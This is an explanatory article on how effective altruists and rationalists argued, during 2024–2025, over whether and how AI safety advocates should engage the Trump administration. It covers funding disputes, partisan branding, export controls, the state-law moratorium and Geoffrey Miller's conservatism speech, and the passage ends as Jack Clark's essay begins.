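# The effective altruist and rationalist debate over engaging the Trump administration on AI

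## Who is taking part, and why AI safety was seen as a Democratic cause

In November 2024, Donald Trump won the US presidential election and Republicans won both houses of Congress. AI safety advocates, the people and groups who press for policy to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, then had to decide how to deal with an administration whose politics few of them shared. They disagreed about how to do this, mostly in public and during 2025.

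Many of the people in this debate belong to one or both of two overlapping communities. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it supplies much of the money and staff for work on AI risk. The rationalists are the community around LessWrong, a forum whose members were discussing AI risk long before most politicians had heard of it. Effective altruists have their own forum, the EA Forum. On both sites, grant-makers, grantees and critics answer one another in the same threads. Much of the evidence in this debate comes from these comments, which are often posted under usernames and sometimes repeat what the writer heard in private.

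Two newsletters also carried the argument, and their writers have interests in it. Shakeel Hashim edits Transformer, a weekly briefing on AI for policymakers. When he opened it to the public, he told readers that he had been head of communications at the Centre for Effective Altruism, had advised many AI safety organisations, and believed governments needed to regulate AI. According to Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics*, its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a grant-making adviser known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism publishes the newsletter, and funders neither choose stories nor review them. In Transformer's *What Ted Cruz's SANDBOX Act would actually do*, from September 2025, Hashim quoted a critic of the Republican senator's bill from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, and disclosed that the institute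 funds his publisher. Some on the right have criticised such arrangements, as in the Washington Examiner's *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. Tarbell's director, Cillian Crosson, replied that Tarbell's fellows and their newsrooms keep complete autonomy. Even so, Transformer's main funder is a party to one of the disputes below.

Jack Clark writes Import AI, a newsletter about AI research that he says in *About* has 70,000 readers a week. He also co-founded Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and ran its policy work throughout 2025. During the main part of the debate, he was therefore commenting on AI policy while leading policy work for a company with its own aims in Washington, including export controls and transparency rules. In March 2026 Anthropic made him Head of Public Benefit and put Sarah Heck in charge of public policy.

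### Four courses of action

Some participants wanted to influence the administration by offering it advice, staff or proposals that fit its aims. Others looked for allies on the populist right, which includes national conservatives and other Trump supporters who distrust large technology companies. Their distrust of these companies puts them at odds with the tech right, the investors and executives allied with Trump who favour fast AI development and little regulation. Some advocates preferred to stay nonpartisan, working with legislators of both parties and keeping AI safety out of electoral fights. Others favoured opposition, which could range from blocking the administration's AI policy to trying to weaken or replace the administration itself.

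A single organisation can mix these courses to some degree, but this is harder for the field as a whole, because a Republican staffer who learns that one safety group has campaigned against the president may well refuse to work with the next one. Each course therefore depended on partisan branding, the habit among politicians and the public of treating a cause as belonging to one party. By late 2024 AI safety was already branded as Democratic.

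### People, politics and the executive order

AI safety was seen as a Democratic cause partly because of the politics of the people who work on it. In spring 2024, AE Studio, a software company that also does research on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), surveyed about 250 effective altruists and 125 alignment researchers. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, published that May, reported that roughly 80% of the effective altruists and 55% of the alignment researchers called themselves progressive to some extent. Six people across the two samples, or 1.6%, called themselves conservative. AE Studio used this result after the election in *Making a conservative case for alignment*, which argued for engagement and said that over 98% of those surveyed did not identify as conservative.

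The 98% figure combines progressives with everyone else who is not a conservative, including many respondents who wrote in their own label, so it does not mean that 98% were Democrats. AE Studio also recruited nearly all its respondents by posting on LessWrong and the EA Forum, so a conservative who works on AI policy in Washington and reads neither site was unlikely to be counted. The general picture is probably still right. Among 2,078 effective altruists who answered a broader set of questions later in 2024, 70% placed themselves on the left and 4.5% on the right.

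Luke Muehlhauser, who leads Open Philanthropy's work on AI governance and policy, wrote on the EA Forum in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024) that most people in AI governance are also personally left of centre and have more contacts on that side. He added that reducing AI risks is not an inherently liberal or conservative goal, and that work with conservative audiences was therefore "especially urgent and neglected".

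A cause with left-leaning staff need not itself lean left, but politicians were also dividing along party lines. *Making a conservative case for alignment* mentions a letter to OpenAI about its safety procedures, signed by five Democrats and no Republicans. AE Studio suspected that members of both parties would have signed the same letter six to eight months earlier. It blamed the left for conflating extinction risk with concerns about biased software, and worried that the right would dismiss all safety work as "woke AI".

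In October 2023 President Biden signed an executive order on AI that, among other things, required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. Trump repealed it when he returned to office. In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy, which lobbied Congress for safety legislation, published *Shift Resources to Advocacy Now*, which called for moving money and staff from research into lobbying. A commenter on LessWrong raised the danger of becoming tied to one party and thought this had already happened. The commenter attributed it to advocates taking technocratic proposals to the people in power, who happened to be the Biden administration, rather than to advocates showing partisan instincts. The administration adopted some of the proposals, and in the commenter's view "that alone was enough to create lasting Republican opposition"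 to an issue that had been fairly neutral.

Another commenter questioned the word "lasting", arguing that Republicans opposed whatever Biden had supported, but only weakly, and that some Republicans in Congress were backing protections for AI whistleblowers that same week. Green-Lowe tended to agree. He said the Republican staffers he had met in 2025 were not hostile to reducing catastrophic risk and were waiting to learn the administration's official position. But he thought advocates had made a tactical error by backing an executive order, which has no co-sponsors. He had advised them to endorse only bills with co-sponsors from both parties.

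The first commenter defended the order on the grounds that many people believed Congress would do nothing significant soon, and that executive action looks attractive if the danger is close. Green-Lowe replied that advocates have to accept a refusal from legislators, because going around them "will quickly and predictably backfire". He also thought the order was a poor use of goodwill. A company could have reported that its model seemed risky and then released it anyway, so real protection needed further measures, which the order made harder to pass. The commenter still saw some value in the order because it had made safety testing more visible, and because a company that must report bad results has a strong reason to have fewer of them.

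Nobody in the thread could show that the order caused the hostility. Green-Lowe attributed half of it to a general Republican dislike of regulation, which would have existed without the order. His two-party rule also has a drawback. He admitted that he had not been especially optimistic about Congress passing his group's bill, and that the strategy was chiefly to have legislation ready for a crisis. That may be too long to wait for someone who expects the crisis to be the catastrophe itself. Still, the rule is an easy precaution wherever a Republican sponsor can be found, and nobody in the exchange objected to Green-Lowe's closing point that advocates of every strategy should want more bipartisan work.

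### The dispute over Good Ventures' money

The sharpest dispute was over whether the field's largest funder had pushed AI policy work to the left. Good Ventures is the foundation of Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Open Philanthropy investigated and recommended grants, most of which Good Ventures paid for. In June 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding several areas, but it did not publish a list. On the eve of the election, Tremlett (2024) asked on the EA Forum who had been affected, in *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?*

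On 6 November, the day after the vote, a commenter there reposted a charge by Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the organisation behind LessWrong. Habryka wrote that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund anything "even slightly right of center in any policy work". He put this down to Moskovitz, who was active in the Democratic Party and, Habryka believed, did not want any association with right-wing causes. He argued that policy groups would avoid the right because engaging with it might lose them all their funding, and that this would polarise AI policy "with billions of dollars". Habryka labelled his remarks as speculation, though he was confident of the broad trend. He also had a stake in the matter, since Lightcone had lost its own funding from Open Philanthropy. Months earlier, Moskovitz had objected to people who explained the cuts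 as public relations. He said that energy, attention, stress and political influence all limited him more than capital did.

Zachary Robinson, the head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, called Habryka's charge "false", and Habryka asked for evidence. One commenter pointed to a grant that supported conservative work on foreign aid, but the recipient was a Norwegian think tank. Habryka gave an AI model a spreadsheet of Open Philanthropy's 2024 grants, and it found no right-of-centre American policy organisation among them. Jeff Kaufman, another Forum user, suggested checking for left-of-centre grants too. The model marked 11 of 151 grants as left of centre, sometimes for weak reasons. For example, it counted a grant for advocacy on Korean foreign aid because Madeleine Albright had co-founded the firm that received it. Most of the grants had no obvious partisan leaning. These counts fit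 Habryka's suspicion, but a list of grants made doesn't show which proposals Open Philanthropy turned down, or whether any conservative group applied.

Habryka's position was also narrower than the sentence people quoted. In a comment that another user copied into Tremlett's thread, he accepted that Open Philanthropy funded explicitly bipartisan work, such as Horizon, which runs a policy fellowship, and he thought many of Open Philanthropy's staff would gladly support more groups on the right. But he alleged that Horizon's funding would be in danger if one of its alumni became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the programme, whereas a prominent Democrat doing the same would cause no such trouble. Neither side could test this prediction, because the event had not happened.

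Muehlhauser's post of 14 November was meant to correct misconceptions of this sort. He wrote that Open Philanthropy regularly recommended right-of-centre AI policy work "to several funders". A reader named Jason noticed that the sentence did not mention Good Ventures. He did not object to donors declining work that conflicts with their values, but he thought that a funder this large should be open about what it will not fund, so that others can adjust, for instance by earning money to donate instead of working in the field. Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures had indicated "some time ago" that it was not the right funder for some kinds of right-of-centre AI policy advocacy. He said the boundaries were fuzzy and might change, but were far from the total aversion that Habryka had described. Another user asked which kinds of advocacy he meant and got no answer in the thread.

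By then the two men agreed on more of the facts than their tone suggests. If Habryka's claim was about what Open Philanthropy's staff wanted, it was wrong, as he had acknowledged. As a claim about Good Ventures' money, it was exaggerated but had some basis. The two men continued to disagree about whether the restriction did any harm.

Muehlhauser thought it should change people's plans very little. His team had been searching for right-of-centre opportunities for years, and other donors had "millions (maybe tens of millions)" available for them, but there were too few proposals good enough to recommend. He encouraged anyone who wanted to start such a group to do so and apply. He added that Good Ventures did directly fund many grantees who dealt with Republicans, and that they would probably do more of it under the new government.

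Habryka replied that founders have good reason not to start if they know that the dominant funder is reluctant and that the remaining donors reject most of what Open Philanthropy sends them. He called this a "large negative incentive" for anyone considering more work with the political right. He also did not believe that good people were scarce. He thought Muehlhauser's team mostly never met the people who could do the work, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. He knew of one or two projects on the right that had eventually found funding, and he judged Open Philanthropy's involvement in them slightly unhelpful. Muehlhauser guessed that his colleagues had thought those proposals weak despite their politics.

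They also disagreed about how much of the funding came from Good Ventures. Habryka estimated that it supplied about 95% of the giving that Open Philanthropy influenced, or some $600 million a year. Muehlhauser said this was untrue, particularly of his own team. His post had said that Open Philanthropy helped move tens of millions of dollars from other donors to groups working on catastrophic risks in the past year. That is small compared with $600 million, but the larger figure includes global health and other causes, and Habryka granted that Good Ventures' share could be substantially lower in AI policy, the field at issue here.

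Good proposals would be scarce if few conservatives cared about catastrophic AI risk, but also if those who did care had heard that the main funder was closed to them. The scarcity Muehlhauser cited therefore doesn't show which explanation is right. Distinguishing them would require a record of strong applications that failed everywhere, or testimony from people who gave up on founding a group because of what they had heard. Habryka offered only one or two unnamed cases, while Muehlhauser relied on years of searching by the organisation whose reputation on the right was in question. On this evidence, it seems likely that the restriction discouraged some people, but it is quite unclear how many.

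On 1 October 2025 Open Philanthropy announced that Good Ventures was now open to "a wider range of recommendations in right-of-center AI policy", which the foundation would consider case by case for the time being. That autumn David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, was attacking the influence of effective altruist money. Open Philanthropy did not consider the change a large one, because it was working more and more with other donors and expected to find money for the most promising projects either way. It hoped to develop clearer parameters over time, but until then conservative AI policy groups had no published account of what Good Ventures would refuse to fund.

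## November 2024 to summer 2025: the first arguments for and against engagement

Many people working on AI risk thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, might arrive before Trump left office in January 2029. A strategy post on the EA Forum in early 2025 noted that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had recently said they expected it within three years. The writer put the median date on two forecasting sites, Metaculus and Manifold, at roughly 2030, which made AGI somewhat more likely to come after this presidency than during it, but thought even a 30% chance of it arriving within four years could justify treating that case as a top priority. If it did, the Trump administration would decide how the government responded, and advocates who had waited for a friendlier president would be too late to influence that response.

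The same writer gave the Democrats a 70% chance of winning the House in 2026 and a 50% chance of winning the presidency in 2028, and so warned against alienating the left. Much of the later disagreement depended on how people weighed these two considerations.

### Three cases for engagement

AE Studio had been meeting Republicans for some months before the election, in case Trump won. It described these meetings in *Making a conservative case for alignment* in mid-November 2024. Its staff had spoken to people from the House task force on AI, senior congressional staffers and think tank researchers. They began with technical basics, such as how little developers know about what happens inside their models, and then gave examples of weak security at the leading AI companies and of Chinese theft of intellectual property. They made no specific requests until the listener understood how large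 a change AI might bring. AE Studio reported that people who reached this point started proposing measures themselves, including more money for the US AI Safety Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, and preparations for AGI at the Pentagon.

When lawmakers asked how to solve alignment, AE Studio proposed a public and private research effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which would fund many neglected approaches in the hope that a few would succeed. This suited Republicans who disliked regulation, because it restricted nobody. AE Studio thought the new government would not tolerate a large "alignment tax", the performance a developer gives up to make a system safe. The plan therefore relied on the hope of finding methods that make systems both safer and more capable. If no such methods exist, a national project could still produce good research, but companies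 would have little reason to use it.

AE Studio's account is decent evidence that some Republicans would listen, but weak evidence that they would act, because a staffer can be impressed in a meeting without the office doing anything afterward. AE Studio also did not name any of the people it met, and it admitted that it had at first felt uncomfortable recommending its own line of research in Washington.

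AE Studio wanted the outreach done by "genuine conservatives (not just people who are kinda pretending to be)". It advised others to build relationships around values they really shared, without feigning allegiance. This advice is hard to follow because the field has so few conservatives.

Some readers disliked the claim that America had to lead China in both capabilities and safety. One answered with a dialogue about two drivers playing Chicken, in which each is sure he can swerve in time but the contest tempts both to wait longer and longer. Another liked AE Studio's outreach but thought it should leave room for diplomacy. This reader argued that a Republican president could sign a deal with China if it clearly served American interests and inspectors could verify it, since Reagan had negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union and Trump's first administration had helped bring about the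 Abraham Accords between Israel and several Arab states.

Also between the election and the inauguration, a group that had been studying how the US government might take more control of AI companies made a broader case on the EA Forum. It expected national security, followed closely by economic interests, to dominate any AI regulation over the next four years, and advised safety projects to work where their aims overlapped with those interests. For example, closer monitoring of the chip supply chain would make it harder to smuggle chips to China and give the government practice in tracking the computing power that dangerous models need. It added that new projects should at least not advocate anything explicitly counter to those interests.

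Dean Ball, a policy writer sceptical of regulation, went further in *AI Safety Under Republican Leadership* (2024), arguing that Republicans were better placed than Democrats to take major AI risks seriously. He complained that the Biden administration used every policy to advance all its other priorities. His main example was the AI Risk Management Framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which advises developers and corporate users to consult environmental groups, trade associations and many others about equity, the planet and the economy. The framework is voluntary, but some state bills made it a minimum standard for compliance. Ball thought this approach left no room for technical priorities and had already turned many Republicans against AI safety.

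He believed that Republicans, once persuaded that the risks deserved study, might "hire good technical talent and let them cook". He called this an opportunity and said it would not happen by default. It would take effort and probably compromise from a movement he described as largely affiliated with the left. He considered catastrophic risk a scientific concern that did not yet warrant strict regulation, so his essay offered much more to advocates who wanted research and testing than to those who wanted binding rules.

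### How the forecasts had fared by August 2025

The EA Forum group correctly predicted that Republicans would remove Biden's rules and avoid new limits on AI companies. On 11 February 2025 Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not "AI safety". Mintz's *Vice President Vance Delivers Remarks at AI Summit, Overviews AI Priorities* (2025) lists the four priorities he gave: keeping American AI the global standard, avoiding excessive regulation, removing ideological bias and helping workers. Safety advocates remembered his line, quoted in The Washington Times (2025), that the AI future "is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". But he added that he did not mean that "all concerns about safety go out the window", which Hodges's *Vance Outlines an Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025) reported approvingly.

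The group also thought that treaties purely about AI safety had little chance. Vance refused to sign the summit's final statement, according to Deseret News (2025). The statement was not binding, so a treaty that limited American companies would presumably have fared worse.

The group warned that repealing Biden's executive order would dismantle the AI Safety Institute, but it also suspected that Republicans mostly wanted to put their own name on AI policy and had no deep objection to much of the existing work. This suspicion proved correct in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety", but kept it testing models for dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons.

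The group's least accurate forecast was that Trump would maintain and escalate Biden's restrictions on advanced chips. Biden's officials had issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025. Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* (2025) explains that the rule would have required licences worldwide for certain advanced chips and put the first export controls on model weights, the files that contain a trained model. The administration dropped the rule on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply. In *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security said the rule burdened companies and insulted dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier. The bureau promised a replacement, and on the same day issued guidance on the risks of using Huawei's chips and on how to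 stop American chips from being diverted.

The administration also changed its mind about chip sales to China. In April it restricted the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier controls. In July it agreed to let sales resume, and in August it arranged to take 15% of the revenue. The group had ranked national security above economic interests, but by the end of the summer exporters had mostly got their way where the two conflicted over chips. This matters for the group's advice because chip controls were where it saw the clearest overlap between safety and Republican aims.

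The AI Action Plan, which the White House published on 23 July, was more encouraging to those who had argued for engagement. It gave the Republican staffers Green-Lowe had met the official position they had been waiting for. Most of the plan was about removing regulation, building data centres and exporting American AI to allies. It told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding money, three weeks after the Senate had rejected a moratorium on such rules. But it also called for research into interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and control, government testing of advanced models for national security risks, and screening of orders for synthetic DNA. It recommended exploring ways to verify the location of advanced chips, a measure that the EA Forum group had thought would be hard to get adopted.

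This is close to the narrow technical programme that Ball had described, though the plan also called for NIST to remove diversity and climate change from its framework. Ball had joined the White House science office in April and helped draft the plan. His experience supports AE Studio's advice about sending people whose politics fit, but the plan only made recommendations and required nothing of AI companies. All three cases had also counted on Elon Musk's closeness to Trump as a route for concern about AI risk, but Musk had left the government at the end of May and fallen out with the president within days.

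### Leicht's objections

Anton Leicht, who writes about the politics of AI, published *The Real Sycophancy Problem* soon after the diffusion rule was rescinded. He had seen organisations fill their proposals with phrases about beating China and securing American supremacy, and he thought most of them were making a mistake, whatever one's opinion of Trump.

Leicht first argued that a group loses credibility if it spends years asking for strict regulation and then adopts Republican language just after a Republican victory. The motive is obvious to political staff, who see everyone else trying the same thing. He thought AI policy groups were especially bad at making this shift because the field was young, few of its people knew party politics, and it had no trusted Republicans to speak for it. Some groups called a project "America First" merely because it was in the United States. A group that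 fails in this way ends up worse off than before, because officials who had regarded it as a fairly neutral source of expertise now see it as a political actor.

Leicht argued that a group that did convince Republicans would lose support among Democrats, since a show of loyalty is only believable if it involves a sacrifice. Democrats were looking for a technology policy to rival Trump's, and a group aligned with Republicans would have little say in it. Democrats might also oppose sensible measures because they had come to associate them with Trump, and repeal them on returning to power. Leicht thought an even worse outcome was most likely, in which advocates would fail to change Republican policy but still look right-wing enough for Democrats to reject them.

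Leicht also answered the objection that the Democrats' return will not matter if AGI comes first. He argued that after advanced AI arrived, governments would still have years of decisions to make about jobs, the economy and the balance of power between countries. He made an exception for scenarios in which AI rapidly improves itself, and accepted that people who expect this might be justified in dismissing most of his argument. But he doubted that they would get far in three years by learning to present their case in terms that appeal to Republicans. The exception is large, since rapid self-improvement is what many rationalists fear most.

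He also worried that a policy group that got used to pleasing one government would discard proposals that merely could not pass in the current Congress, along with those that could never pass and should be discarded. The EA Forum group's advice to avoid anything counter to the administration's interests would have this effect.

Borrowed language can also help policies that advocates oppose. Leicht's example was the diffusion rule. Most AI policy experts wanted to limit the spread of advanced chips, but the administration defended its decisions to drop the rule and allow large exports to the Middle East by talking about winning the AI race, as many of those experts had been doing for months. Leicht rightly warned against overselling this point. Trump's officials hardly needed advocates to teach them to talk about competition with China, and they would probably have dropped the rule even if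 safety groups had avoided talking about a race.

Leicht did not object to all engagement. He thought some proposals really fit Republican aims, including those on competition with China, trusted manufacturing and the effect of AI on American workers. Groups working on these, he thought, should say so. He saw no natural fit for friendlier treaties with China, extensive oversight of AI companies, cooperation with European regulators or chip controls that hurt American exporters. He thought groups with those priorities could keep a reputation for independent expertise or help the Democrats write their platform.

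He and AE Studio therefore agreed that advocates should not pretend to be conservative. *The current AI strategic landscape*, an EA Forum post that suggested ways to interest the right in AI safety, also expressed "zero interest in pretending to be conservative" and equally little in making conservatives pretend to be leftists. The remaining dispute was over how much of the safety agenda an honest conservative could win support for. The record up to August suggests that testing and research could gain acceptance but binding rules could not.

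### The case for opposition

Others thought the discussion assumed too much about the government. In early 2025 an anonymous writer on the EA Forum argued that the Republican Party under Trump was no longer substantially committed to democracy. The writer expected democratic backsliding, in which an elected government gradually weakens elections, courts and civil liberties. The writer thought this might leave the country with elections in which parties did not compete on equal terms.

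On AI, the writer worried that business magnates would gain unusual political power. Owners of AI companies would not welcome attempts to slow them down, and might get the state to pressure safety advocates. Effective altruists would also be tempted to abandon work that annoyed Republicans, such as foreign aid, to protect their influence over AI.

The writer, who stayed anonymous for fear of retaliation, understood the appeal of keeping quiet but opposed it morally and thought it would not work. Advocacy depends on people being free to criticise the government and on officials having some reason to listen. If democracy fails, advocates lose both, however careful they have been. This argument is sound for the movement as a whole over a long period. But an individual organisation may still protect itself for a few years by staying silent, and those years matter most to someone who expects AGI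 by 2028. The writer also assumed that democracy was declining. Another forum user, writing in early 2025, thought such fears were extremely unlikely to come true and did not expect Trump to openly defy a court order or pursue a third term.

By December 2025, Ozy Brennan, a blogger in the effective altruist community, thought that events had settled the matter. In *American effective altruists should probably donate to political candidates*, Brennan wrote that Trump had defied court orders, prosecuted people who had investigated him and hinted at an unconstitutional third term. (A reader disputed the claim about court orders.) Brennan also cited the destruction of USAID, the foreign aid agency, and the prospect that an administration with little interest in expert advice would write the rules for AGI.

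Brennan recommended giving money directly to candidates, mostly Democrats who could win Republican seats. Brennan also urged donors who cared about AI safety to support Alex Bores and Scott Wiener, state legislators from New York and California who had promoted AI regulation and were running for Congress. Federal law lets a person give a candidate at most $7,000 per election cycle, half for the primary and half for the general election. The same limit applies to Dustin Moskovitz, so ordinary donors' money is needed here in a way that it is not in causes a billionaire can fund entirely. Donations to independent groups are exempt from the limit, but Brennan noted that candidates pay less than those groups for advertising and can plan their spending as a whole.

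A reader objected that none of this showed that a campaign donation did more good than one to an AI safety group or a malaria charity, a comparison Brennan had not attempted.

Months earlier, a forum user had suggested that effective altruists had undervalued helping in the 2024 election. Another replied that effective altruists were not good at politics, citing the failed attempt to remove Sam Altman from OpenAI and the part that people worried about AI safety had played in starting an AI arms race. This critic thought it would be better to find and support others who were good at politics. Someone else pointed out that open support for the Democrats would have made it harder to work with Trump after he won. A third commenter defended the movement, saying that campaigns also need people who will tell them unwelcome truths about the data.

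Donating partly avoids the critic's objection, because it leaves the campaigning to politicians. Donors still need political judgement to choose candidates, and for races unrelated to AI, Brennan mostly adopted the choices of Matthew Yglesias, a political commentator. Brennan also thought that anyone willing and able to take a job in the administration should probably take it, and should not donate, because political donations are public and a record of giving to Democrats can keep an applicant from being hired. The movement can therefore both oppose and engage with the administration, but only if different people do each.

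### Do advocates cause polarisation?

Leicht's warnings and the fear of donating to Democrats both make sense only if what advocates do affects whether AI safety becomes a partisan issue. People on LessWrong were still arguing about this in 2026. Some blamed the field's work with the Biden administration for alienating Trump's supporters. One commenter replied that individual choices had mattered much less than it seemed, because in a two-party system any issue that voters care about enough becomes partisan. The commenter expected this to happen to AI by 2028 whatever rationalists and effective altruists had done. If so, advocates should try to keep the subject quiet for as long as possible and pass bipartisan bills while few people are watching.

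*AI safety can't afford a second cause*, a 2026 LessWrong essay, attributed polarisation to both hostile interests and undisciplined advocates. It argued that fossil fuel companies spent decades presenting climate action as left-wing, and that activists made this easier by also campaigning on many other left-wing causes. It therefore asked AI safety advocates to stop commenting publicly on housing, immigration and the Middle East. A commenter found the climate comparison too simple, since supporters of Reform UK, a right-wing British party, are about evenly split on climate action. The British example suggests that a country's parties and institutions affect polarisation, but it doesn't show how much American activists contributed.

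On 30 November 2026 another LessWrong user, garrison (2026), questioned in *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* whether partisan support does any harm once an issue is popular. Trump had retreated on tariffs and on the federal operation in Minneapolis under intense partisan criticism, because the policies were unpopular. When the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders publicly opposed Flock surveillance cameras, many people on the right said they disliked Sanders but agreed. garrison concluded from this that donors should fund groups on both the left and the right, and that making AI a bigger issue was the most likely way to move Trump.

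These are a few chosen examples, and climate change fits the theory poorly. Most Americans have for years told pollsters that they want the government to do more about it, and Republicans in Congress have mostly refused. The argument also applies only to issues that are already prominent and popular. AI barely featured in the 2024 campaign, so Republicans deciding what to think of AI safety that winter had little reason to fear public opinion and could judge it largely by who supported it.

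## Autumn 2025: populist allies and attacks from the White House

In the early hours of 1 July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from Trump's main budget bill. The moratorium was a form of preemption, in which a federal rule overrides state laws. It would have stopped states from regulating AI without replacing their laws with federal regulation. In *How MAGA learned to love AI safety*, published in Transformer, Woolf wrote that the moratorium failed after left-wing Democrats and union leaders opposed it, as did much of Trump's base.

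Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, feared the moratorium would undo protections for children that her legislature had just passed. Arkansas governor Sarah Huckabee Sanders, once Trump's press secretary, sent Congress a letter signed by 16 other governors. They supported the bill and "American AI dominance", but opposed losing their states' powers. Marjorie Taylor Greene said she had voted for the bill in the House without knowing the moratorium was in it. Senate rules let Republicans pass a budget bill without Democratic votes, but a few Republican opponents, including Josh Hawley and Rand Paul, were enough to endanger the provision. Ted Cruz and Marsha Blackburn negotiated a five-year version with some exemptions, but it collapsed after Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and others complained to Blackburn's office.

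The count of 99 overstates the opposition. Mark Beall of the bipartisan AI Policy Network recalled that by then everyone had realised "the votes weren't there", so many of the 99 were probably abandoning a measure they knew would fail. Still, the populist right had beaten the tech right on a question that mattered to AI safety advocates. It acted mainly to protect children and states' rights, and catastrophic risk played little part. Some religious conservatives had deeper objections to building a mind greater than the human one, but a group of Christian ministers who wrote to the White House in May wanted AI to accelerate "responsibly", not to slow down.

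### The National Conservatism speech

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, is a conservative and an established member of the AI safety community. In early September he spoke in Washington at the National Conservatism conference, which had about 1,200 registered attendees, including administration staff. He posted the text of his talk on LessWrong as *My talk on AI risks at the National Conservatism conference last week* (geoffreymiller, 2025).

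Miller told his audience that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI vastly smarter than all humans, would be disastrous for human survival, education, work, marriage and religion. He began with extinction but moved on quickly because he had found that many people thought it too speculative. Most of the speech described what would happen if the AI companies got the future they wanted. He said machines would take every job and leave every family on welfare. He compared the machines to immigrants who would never assimilate, and he predicted that AI tutors would teach children the secular, left-wing values of the Bay Area.

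Miller wanted a global shutdown of work on superintelligence, and he asked conservatives to treat the developers as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith". He rejected the objection that China would build superintelligence if America did not. He argued that the two countries were racing off a cliff, and that neither would want to cheat on a ban once it understood this. That follows only if both governments believe that nobody can control a superintelligence, because a government that thought it could control one would still be tempted to cheat.

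He defended the alliance in LessWrong comments on a news report about the conference. He argued that national conservatives had influence in Washington, and that working with conservatives who already favoured regulation, a pause or treaties was an effective way to fight Sacks and the investor Marc Andreessen. He thought the safety community had neglected such conservatives because many on the left assumed that Trump's supporters were too stupid to understand the issue.

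When one reader asked whether advocates needed to ally with "these people", another said yes, because an ally is different from a friend. The second reader pointed out that America had allied with the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and argued that when someone sincerely offers to help save the world, "you hold your nose and shake their hand".

One commenter doubted that the populists had the kind of reason to keep fighting that Stalin had when German armies were in his country. Many of their complaints seemed to be that AI disagreed with them politically, and a company could satisfy them with a conservative chatbot that was no safer than any other. The commenter also thought the movement was loyal to Trump above any principle, which gave it "a single point of failure", because many of these allies would disappear if Trump decided that AI was good. The commenter would have trusted the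 Catholic Church more as an ally.

Miller asked how many Trump supporters the commenter had talked to about AI safety. The commenter was relying on the quotations in the article and on how the movement had behaved over other issues. The moratorium fight is some evidence for Miller, since Bannon, Greene and Hawley had all attacked part of the president's bill. But a politician risks much less by opposing one clause than by opposing Trump after he has made the matter personal.

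Miller had dismissed his critics' reluctance as "leftist virtue-signaling". The same commenter replied that people had good reason not to associate themselves with a government that was doing things the commenter considered plainly illegal, but then set the objection aside, arguing that survival mattered more than even liberal democracy. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2% therefore has much less reason to accept such allies than someone who, like Miller, puts it well over 50%.

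Other readers discussed what the two sides could agree on. One expected national conservatives to support protection for American workers, but not technical safety research or measures to spread the wealth that AI creates. Another counted eleven complaints in the article and judged only two to be protectionist. This reader thought both sides believed that unaccountable Silicon Valley executives should not rule over everyone and that America should not sacrifice everything to beat China. The first reader replied that Democrats already supported the useful items on the list, so national conservatives would matter only as occasional tie-breakers, as in the moratorium fight.

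This concedes more to Miller than it seems to, because a tie-breaker can decide the result while Republicans control the Senate. But people who all dislike a bill can block it together, while a ban on superintelligence would need them to want the same thing. It would be especially hard to get nationalists to support a treaty with China, since some of them want to leave the United Nations. One commenter was not troubled by this and would have been happy with anyone who agreed to stop building AGI, "for whatever reason".

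Kaj Sotala, a longtime LessWrong writer, had expected to like the speech because he approved of appealing to conservatives through their own values. But he objected that much of it demonised everyone associated with building AI, "including much of the AI safety community itself". Miller had said that rationalists were among the people who treat superintelligence as a new god. Sotala feared that listeners who agreed with the speech would discount the people who knew most about technical safety and AI governance.

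Miller did not deny this. He replied that regulation and treaties would not be enough, and that moral stigma was the main tool available. He saw "zero prospect" that technical safety work would slow reckless development, and thought companies often used it to look responsible. He thought bad actors in the industry were fooling a large part of the rationalist and effective altruist community. His plan therefore makes sense for someone who wants to stop AI development altogether, but such an ally could do real damage to those who hoped to build on the research and testing in the AI Action Plan.

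A reader on the EA Forum asked whether Miller really opposed atheism and transhumanism (the use of technology to change human nature), and thought it would be manipulative to imply that he did if he did not. Miller said he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic. He accepted modest genetic selection but objected to people who welcomed the replacement of humanity by machines. AE Studio had said that genuine conservatives should do this work, and Miller was one, but he had still spoken of "our faith" to an audience whose faith he did not share.

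### Jack Clark's essay and David Sacks's reply

On 13 October, Jack Clark published a speech in Import AI that he had given at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley. *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025) compared humanity to a child who sees frightening shapes in a dark bedroom. The child turns on the light and finds a pile of clothes on a chair, but with AI, Clark wrote, the light reveals "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

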